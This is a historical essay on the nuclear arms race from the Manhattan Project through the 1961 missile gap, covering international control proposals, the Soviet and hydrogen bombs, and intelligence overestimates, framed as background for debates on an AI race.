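Secrecy partly explains why work on the bomb continued. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves was convinced by early December 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but tried to limit who knew so that the scientists would keep working. It is unclear how far the news spread. But ignorance can't be the main reason, because everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and work at Los Alamos went on at full speed for the two months before the test.

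The war with Japan was another reason to continue, because some hoped the bomb would end it quickly and save American lives. This was a serious argument, but not one for racing, since Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Officials had shifted their focus from Germany to Japan much earlier than the scientists had. In May 1943 a committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, and Byers finds no sign that anyone systematically considered using it in Europe. In March 1945 Groves recorded that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. He also worried that backing out would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

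Many scientists kept working. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Rotblat found that the reason his colleagues gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Similarly, Teller said he dropped the petition because Oppenheimer had told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

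These are mostly recollections, and people may remember motives that make them look better or, like Teller, worse. The timing is firmer evidence. Hardly anyone left when the original reason for the project disappeared, so that reason must have been only one of those that kept them there, or one they no longer examined.

### Did the scientists have any power?

One view is that the physicists gave up the power they had in 1939. Only a few physicists then understood what fission might lead to, and governments could not build a bomb without them. They asked for government support and then accepted Army control and secrecy. By 1945 they could do little but advise officials who were free to ignore them.

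Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that the scientists never had the power to stop the project. They examined how Szilárd tried and failed to stop the attack on Japan, and how Bohr tried and failed to persuade Churchill to approach the Soviet Union. Both men were eminent, well informed and able to reach people at the top. Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, access and good arguments are not enough, and that only a decision-maker can reliably affect decisions.

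The events of 1941 are a problem for this view, because Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant helped change American policy without holding office. Burja and Lerangis could answer that officials at war were glad to hear about a powerful weapon, and that advice succeeds when it suits the people receiving it. That would also explain why the most influential scientists in 1945, including Oppenheimer and Compton, were those who recommended what the Interim Committee already wanted.

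Besides giving advice, scientists could refuse to work, but the effect depended on where they worked. The Chicago scientists who objected had largely finished their part, so the Army would have lost little if they had resigned. Los Alamos was still hurrying to finish the bombs, and a large group leaving in late 1944 might have delayed the plutonium weapon, though probably not the simpler uranium one. Organising such a group would have been very hard because Groves kept most workers from knowing more than their jobs required, and the Army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes.

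## International control and the Soviet bomb, 1944–1949

By 1944 a few people who knew about the bomb expected the Soviet Union, which was still an ally, to build its own within a few years. They feared a secret arms race if the United States and Britain did not tell the Soviets about the bomb. They proposed international control, which meant putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body so that no country would need to race.

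### Bohr and Bush

Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, Bohr asked for a complete exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect whom or what would happen to existing plants (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

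Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but the president disliked disagreeing with people to their faces. On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed, against Bohr's wishes, not to tell the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). The secrecy kept little from the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, whose spies were already reporting on the project, but it showed him that his allies were hiding it.

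Roosevelt had not consulted Vannevar Bush, who was alarmed when he found out. According to Gosling, Bush warned that leaving the Russians out might well lead to an arms race among the victors. On 30 September he and Conant advised Stimson that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They wanted to publish the science, keep only military and manufacturing details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

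After Hiroshima, Stimson began to argue for international control. In September 1945, days before he retired, he suggested that the United States offer a mutual pause, stopping all weapons work if the Soviet Union did the same. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, preferred to negotiate with what Stimson called the "implied threat of the bomb in his pocket".

According to the Department of Energy, the Cabinet's discussion of Stimson's plan on 21 September turned to whether America should share information about the bomb. About 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen polled that month opposed sharing it. Stimson thought this missed the point. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) records him as saying that "the secret will give itself away".

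Bush made a similar argument in a memorandum to Truman, which Wellerstein quoted in his interview with Grace. He wrote that one path led to "a secret arms race on atomic energy" and the other to collaboration and perhaps eventually control. He proposed sharing basic science but not the details of construction and manufacturing, which he considered the valuable secrets. He argued that the United States could not hide basic science from the Soviet Union without also hiding it from most American scientists, and that the Soviet Union would still learn a good deal by spying while the United States learned little in return. He also wrote that "there is no powder in the gun", because everyone knew that America could not use the bomb to win an argument, so sharing the science would not mean giving up a useful threat.

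At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and refused to be intimidated. In November Byrnes asked Bush for a plan, and Bush proposed three stages. Countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information and set up inspections, and finally all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Britain and Canada accepted the approach, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

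### An authority that would own the uranium

Byrnes still needed a detailed policy, so he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the panel's leading physicist. The panel wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

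The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to notice small amounts going missing or guess what the government intended. The panel therefore wanted to move all dangerous work from governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. This would simplify inspection, because any such mine or plant under national control would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do its own research on weapons, partly so that its staff could recognise new dangers.

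Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel from the Authority. This was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The panel admitted that a country with enough skill could undo the mixing, but relied heavily on the idea. Groves and several scientists soon criticised it as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that it was misguided.

A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The panel proposed spreading the plants among several countries so that no major power would start far ahead of the others if the system collapsed. A seizure would also be obvious, so the other countries could start on their own bombs before the offender had many. The plan could not prevent cheating, but it would give warning and reduce what a cheat could gain.

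The hardest part was getting from an American monopoly to such a system. The United States would go on making bombs until the Authority existed, and then hand over its materials and plants in phases. The panel did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or given to the United Nations.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the new commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a very different plan.

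| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mines and plants** | The Authority owns them all | The Authority runs only the most dangerous; private firms mine and refine | Governments keep them |
| **First steps** | Countries set up the Authority | The Soviet Union submits to a survey of its resources | All countries ban the bomb |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives up bomb work in phases | The United States gives up little in the early stages | The United States destroys them within three months |
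| **Violations** | Other countries get warning and can respond | Violators face swift punishment, possibly atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Not a central issue | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |

Baruch's opposition to the veto got the most attention. The United Nations Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed punishment against itself. But Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that other countries would still be free to act against a violator, even by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant for this reason, and think Baruch emphasized it so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

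The order of the steps mattered more. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrets of its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important. If the Americans then withdrew, they would still have their bombs and would know where the Soviet mines were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

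The commission voted in December 1946. Ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which killed it.

### Why control failed

One explanation for the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan is that the terms were unfair. In *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz summarises their paper in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

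Wallace's card game supports this explanation, but fairer terms might not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise a problem that any plan would have faced. Suppose the Americans needed at least an amount of access A to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, and the Soviet government would tolerate at most an amount B before it felt that inspectors were putting its security at risk. Agreement was possible only if

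A ≤ B

In 1946, verifying international control of atomic energy would have required very extensive access to the Soviet Union. Maurer (2018) writes that inspectors would have needed to go anywhere, at any time, for any reason. The Soviet Union would accept almost no access, because Stalin opposed foreign inspection missions and relied on secrecy to hide Soviet weakness. Baruch made agreement harder by demanding access first, but the international authority that Acheson and Lilienthal proposed would also have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines.

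Many American officials did not want to give up the bomb either. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Most officials also expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency in preventing a race. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda value. The Soviet government was doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

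Secrecy and domestic politics made agreement even less likely. American officials feared that serious talks would reveal how few bombs they had, or expose their secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union could steal, and news of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 seemed to confirm it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of that year on a separate fight to keep the American programme out of military hands. But these problems probably did not decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement, because there were so many other obstacles.

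### Could Stalin have accepted any version?

Stalin would presumably have accepted Gromyko's plan, though historians think the Soviet government offered it mainly as propaganda. The plan would have required the United States to destroy its atomic bombs within three months and let the Soviet Union block enforcement. The more important question is whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that the Americans could also trust.

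Stalin probably would not have accepted international control of the bomb. Historians think he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not greatly fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would never give up his. The remark therefore leaves unclear whether Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did or because he expected them to keep theirs.

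The United States never made Stimson's offer to stop if the Soviet Union stopped too, so it never found out how Stalin would have responded. A pause would have risked little while only one side had bombs, but someone would still have had to check that the other side had stopped, and Stalin would not let inspectors in. Bohr's proposal had a somewhat better chance because it came a year earlier, before Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, but Stalin would still have had to trust two allies that already had a large lead.

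### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and its physicists independently worked out that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons. The German invasion interrupted the work. According to Ord, the programme revived in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the Americans were building entire towns for theirs.

Spies had told Stalin a good deal about the American project, but he did not spend heavily on a Soviet bomb until the United States had used one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of the work. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe thinks the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project.

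Klaus Fuchs, the most important spy, worked at Los Alamos with the British team and in 1945 gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin's officials decided to copy it because they knew it worked. This saved Soviet physicists from choosing between designs and from many failed experiments, though they still had to check what Fuchs had told them.

The Americans also gave away useful information openly. Groves supported publishing the Smyth Report in August 1945 to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what people could discuss in public. He wrongly thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed, and Soviet scientists could work out from the report which methods were likely to succeed. The first edition also mentioned an unexpected problem at the Hanford reactors, where a product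 of fission absorbed enough neutrons to interfere with the chain reaction. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion, much as Soviet physicists had noticed the missing journal papers earlier in the war.

Spies could not supply uranium, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet forces captured a stock of uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, thought this brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The Soviet Union also developed uranium mines at home and in the parts of eastern Europe it occupied. It tested a copy of the Nagasaki bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

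### Why the Americans were surprised

In 1944, Bush and Conant predicted, nearly correctly, that the American lead would last three or four years. Most later estimates were less accurate. According to a State Department record from October 1945, the scientists expected the secret of construction to last between five and fifteen years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

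Much of the error came from looking down on Soviet industry. Groves compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He also thought the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and would need a revolution in mining methods to use it quickly.

The Americans overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb, and Compton feared in 1942 that Germany was a year ahead. After the war, officials made the opposite mistake and assumed that Soviet engineers could not do what American engineers had already done. Both mistakes supported the case for building bombs. The first implied that America had to hurry, and the second that it could keep its monopoly for years without provoking a dangerous race.

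### Did the American project create its rival?

The timing is the best evidence that the American bomb spurred the Soviet programme. Stalin had known about the American work for years but kept his own programme small, then expanded it enormously within weeks of Hiroshima. The bomb had shown that the money would buy a working weapon, and it gave the United States a power that the Soviet Union lacked. Before 1945, spending so much on unproven physics would have been hard to justify in a country fighting for its survival.

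The American bomb made even countries that did not feel threatened by the United States want their own. Britain was America's closest ally and had no reason to fear an American attack, yet it restarted its own programme after the war and tested a bomb in 1952.

Spying probably made less difference than the existence of the American bomb. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, reported estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information. Those dates are supported by a 1951 test of the Soviet Union's own design, which was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American bomb. On this evidence, Fuchs and the other spies saved the Soviet Union two or three years.

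It is much harder to say when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the Americans had not. Soviet physicists understood the basic principles, and fission was public knowledge, so the American project did not create Soviet interest in a bomb. But it probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by more years than spying did.

The Franck committee had warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. A race did follow, but sparing Japan might not have prevented it. Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb before the New Mexico test, so he would have known that the United States had it even if the Army had never used it.

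The race was one-sided for most of this period. After August 1945, the Soviet Union was racing to catch up with the United States. The United States increased its stockpile from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, but most of its leaders did not think they had a close competitor.

### The agreements that came later

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted some limits. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and limited their defences against missiles.

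Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any agreement had to take it away from the Americans or forbid the Soviets to build one. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Building more weapons no longer made either much safer, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them.

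This argument works best for 1972. A country has little reason to limit its own missile defences unless it accepts that its rival can hit back, and fears a more expensive race if either side tries to escape that position. The argument is less convincing for 1968. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes that year's treaty as a tacit partnership between the superpowers against the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had feared that eight more countries might have them by 1973. The United States would have had good reason to prevent that even if the Soviet Union could not have struck back. Britain and the United States had already tried to control the supply of uranium while they still had a nuclear monopoly.

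Better ways of checking compliance also made agreement easier. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that in September 1949 American aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. The 1963 ban covered tests that countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Technology had reduced A, the access each side needed, to a level the Soviet Union would tolerate.

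The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, shows why such checks mattered. It banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

The limits were also much more modest than those Baruch had proposed. Neither superpower had to give up nuclear weapons or let an international body run its plants, and both went on adding warheads after 1972. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did commit most countries to forgoing a weapon that others already had, which is what the Americans had asked of Stalin. Some of the countries most able to build one, including West Germany and Japan, agreed to this while an American alliance protected them, whereas the Soviet Union had no such protector in 1946.

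## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1949–1961

The first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly on atomic weapons, and within months President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1957 a Soviet rocket test caused similar alarm about long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was in fact working on a hydrogen bomb, but by 1961 it had deployed only a handful of the missiles that American officials feared.

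### The committee that said no

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion. Adding more heavy hydrogen makes the explosion bigger, with no obvious upper limit. After the Soviet test, Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and several officials lobbied for a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Fermi, Rabi and Conant were members.

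In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still opposed an all-out effort to build one. They supported other work on nuclear weapons, including production of more bomb material, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

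They also doubted that the new bomb would be good value. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit the usual rule that the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows as

A ∝ E^(2/3)

and 1,000 times the energy gives 100 times the area.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a statement that nobody should ever build the weapon, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

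Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint more closely to what other countries did. They wanted Truman to invite those countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test from outside the country that conducted it, so the pledge would not need the inspections that Stalin had refused in 1946. But detecting tests could not have revealed secret research.

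Time's *National Affairs* prints an exchange from Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing in which he conceded that the committee's majority statement opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself. Some later accounts describe the committee as opposing only a crash programme.

### Truman's decision and the Soviet response

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually. They said that if the United States held back, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with the bomb.

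Most of the scientists who had objected accepted the decision, and several worked on the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, knew of only one person who left the programme over it. According to *Are you really in a race?*, that was his father, a factory designer who kept his reason secret.

Soviet physicists had reported in 1946 that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the government set up two study groups in 1948, after Fuchs passed on details of Teller's early design. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in one of the groups, proposed a bomb, later called the layer cake, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing.

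Beria asked for draft orders on the hydrogen bomb only after Truman's announcement, and Stalin signed two of them in late February 1950. Beria told Stalin that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed one because its enemy was going to have one. The United States did have a real rival, but the American decision sped up the Soviet program.

| Date | Country | Test | Energy (TNT equivalent) |
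|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 million tons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 500,000 tons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | The layer cake, partly powered by fusion | about 400,000 tons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design that aircraft could carry | 15 million tons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 million tons |

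*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Soviet Union was three years behind the United States, counting from Mike to the November 1955 test of a similar design. People often put the gap at only about ten months because they count from Mike to the layer cake. The layer cake was still a serious weapon. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, note that an aircraft could drop it and that it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

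### Would Stalin have held back too?

Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint on the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or stupidity, and that in both cases they would have pressed on and tried to take advantage of it. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of his memoirs by his friends Susan Eisenhower and Roald Sagdeev, says that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in their dispute over the bomb, and that this embarrassed many of his admirers.

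Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and by the time he wrote this he was a famous critic of the Soviet government. But in 1949 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and his view also helped to justify his own work. That view fits Stalin's behaviour over international control. However, Beria had been occupied with the atomic test and took no action on the hydrogen bomb for five months after it, which is evidence against Sakharov's view. Stalin probably would not have given up the hydrogen bomb, but without Truman's announcement he might have taken longer to order one.

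Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the United States could have waited even if Stalin had not held back. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he imagined that Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had tested the layer cake in August 1953 anyway. The United States would already have had King, which Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet Union would have caught up but not moved ahead.

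American scientists would have detected the Soviet test and recognised that it involved fusion, and the government would have started a crash programme. York estimated that it would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have been at most a few months behind. York thought this delay would hardly have mattered, because going from a first test to a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more factories. By the cube-root rule, the Soviet bomb of 1955 would also have destroyed only about twice the area that King could.

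York thought the Soviet Union would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958, because it would not have had American tests to show that a much better design existed. He believed the Mike test had spurred Soviet physicists on and that its fallout may have given them clues. Holloway says newer documents contradict this. Soviet officials did not know how powerful Mike was and were not sure it involved fusion. The American tests of spring 1954 seem to have prompted the Soviet breakthrough, though the physicists did not work out the design from the fallout. York's main point still holds, because an American government that had held back would not have run the 1954 tests either.

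York knew in hindsight how long the Soviet programme took, which the advisers of 1949 could not, but their argument that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation did not depend on it. It is less certain what the United States would have gained by waiting. York hoped that a delay would leave the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of an agreement at much less than even, but thought the chance worth a small risk because the benefit would have been so large. According to Holloway, the total explosive power of the American stockpile grew from the equivalent of about 70 million tons of TNT in 1953 to billions of tons in 1957.

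### The missile gap

The fear of Soviet missiles began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence soon judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study by a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower of a missile gap.

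The United States relied on bombers to deter an attack, but Soviet missiles might destroy most of the bombers on the ground. The Soviet Union could then attack, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation. A 1960 American estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, covered three possible Soviet missile programmes. Either of the two larger ones would threaten the whole bomber base system by the start of 1961.

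Ellsberg worked on this problem at RAND. He recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. By 1960 the forecasts were lower but still far apart. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the numbers that each agency had predicted:

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
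| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a larger American missile force, made the highest forecast of Soviet missile numbers. In 1961, satellite photographs and information from spies showed that even the lowest forecast was much too high.

Ellsberg wrote that the new estimate was exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. Belfield repeats the figure and dates the estimate to June 1961. But a September memorandum in the State Department's published records shows that the June estimate was 50 to 100. The revised version, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, and the Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Ellsberg's figure was nevertheless close to the truth. According to another State Department document, analysts had concluded by 1963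 that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one site.

The 1961 estimate also suggests why the Soviet Union had so few ICBMs. Its first ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. Meanwhile they had built about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. They postponed an ICBM build-up, though Belfield says they decided against one. The analysts expected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and in October of that year they counted between 105 and 120.

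Ellsberg reasoned that the Soviet Union's only chance to build enough missiles to disarm the United States had been from 1959 to 1962, and that it had not taken that chance. He concluded that Khrushchev, who had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", was bluffing, and that Soviet leaders were not bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The first missile was awkward, which weakens this inference somewhat, but a government determined to strike first might have built many anyway.

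### Why the build-up continued

The United States was already developing an ICBM before anyone talked of a missile gap. Its first flight test failed in June 1957, two months before a successful Soviet test. Belfield suggests that the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. This is therefore hard to accept for the missile itself, though the scare may well have made the American force larger and sped up its deployment.

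Ellsberg's account helps explain why people at RAND did not question the missile gap. He worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer there, and he and a colleague declined to join a generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. They believed they were saving the world and that secret information let them understand the danger better than outsiders could. Ellsberg later said his access to secrets had misled him, because the estimates he trusted were wrong. Officials had sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts, and the government classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, so few people could learn that their work rested on a false premise.

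Secrecy can't fully explain the build-up, because it continued after the government made the main finding public. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech Ellsberg had influenced that the United States knew there was no missile gap. By then the build-up had political support that did not depend on the estimate. John F. Kennedy had used the gap against the Republicans before becoming president, and it is still unclear how far he believed in it. Belfield adds that a programme creates organisations with a stake in its growth, which makes stopping one harder than not starting.

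Analysts' attitude to error also favoured building more weapons. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, they leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence. They rarely considered that Soviet plans might be a reaction to American ones.

Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in number of missiles, because they thought it would not otherwise treat them as equals. The United States had built its missiles partly to close a missile gap that did not exist, and these missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more. They were not the only reason, since American analysts in 1961 already believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs.

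### Do countries usually overestimate their rivals?

Belfield's essay rests mainly on the Manhattan Project and the missile gap. A reader named Stefan objected that both cases support the same conclusion, while Belfield mentions opposite cases only briefly and draws no lesson from them. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, meaning choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Cases chosen this way can show how an outcome happens, but not how often.

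Belfield accepted the point. He replied that he had not tried to show that mistaken races are more common than mistaken failures to race, and that he would like someone to find out whether they are. He wanted to give people two memorable stories so that anyone about to support a sprint would stop and check. The cases serve that purpose, but they give no reason to assume that a feared rival is probably harmless.

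The essay describes two more cases of overestimation. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all. Design flaws kept the M-4 from reaching the continental United States.

The Soviet Union made the other mistake, over biological weapons. The United States ended its programme after President Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 convention banning these weapons, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have reacted in much the same way if the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb.

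Some American leaders also seriously underestimated the Soviet nuclear program. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Groves expected the Soviet Union to take 20 years to build an atomic bomb and that Truman thought it would never succeed.

| Case | What people believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942 | Germany might use atomic bombs in 1943 | Germany had no crash programme |
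| Bomber gap, 1954–1957 | The Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers | It built 93 M-4s in all |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | It would have 50 to 200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | It had about four |
| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States had a hidden programme | It had ended its programme |
| First Soviet bomb | It would probably come in mid-1953 | It came in August 1949 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | It might take more than ten years from 1949 | It took six |

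In most of these cases, people overestimated what a rival had chosen to do and underestimated what it was able to do. The Soviet Union could have built more bombers and missiles than it did, and the United States could have kept its biological weapons. Both underestimates were of Soviet scientists and engineers. Germany fits less well, because the Allies overestimated both its progress and its commitment. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a rival's ability is poor evidence of its plans.

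Broader studies do not show that overestimates are the norm. A researcher writing for Good Authority found that since the 1960s, intelligence agencies had underestimated countries' progress towards nuclear weapons ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme was a major exception. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American intelligence failures, describes a more mixed record, with errors in both directions. American agencies have also tended to overestimate how many countries would build nuclear weapons, partly because they focused too much on what countries were capable of.

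This evidence does not establish how often races are mistaken. The ten-to-one figure concerns how far nuclear programmes had advanced, mostly in countries that were not racing the United States, and excludes bombers and missiles. The quality of intelligence may matter more than any general tendency. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence did well against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and badly against the Soviet Union because nobody had similar control afterwards.

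Underestimating a rival can also help start a race. York recalls that most atomic scientists had expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years of the war, but that officials had forgotten this or had never heard it. The officials were therefore shocked when the Soviets tested a bomb on that schedule in 1949, and they looked for a dramatic response. With a more accurate forecast, they would have had four years to decide what to do.

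## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, 2024–2026

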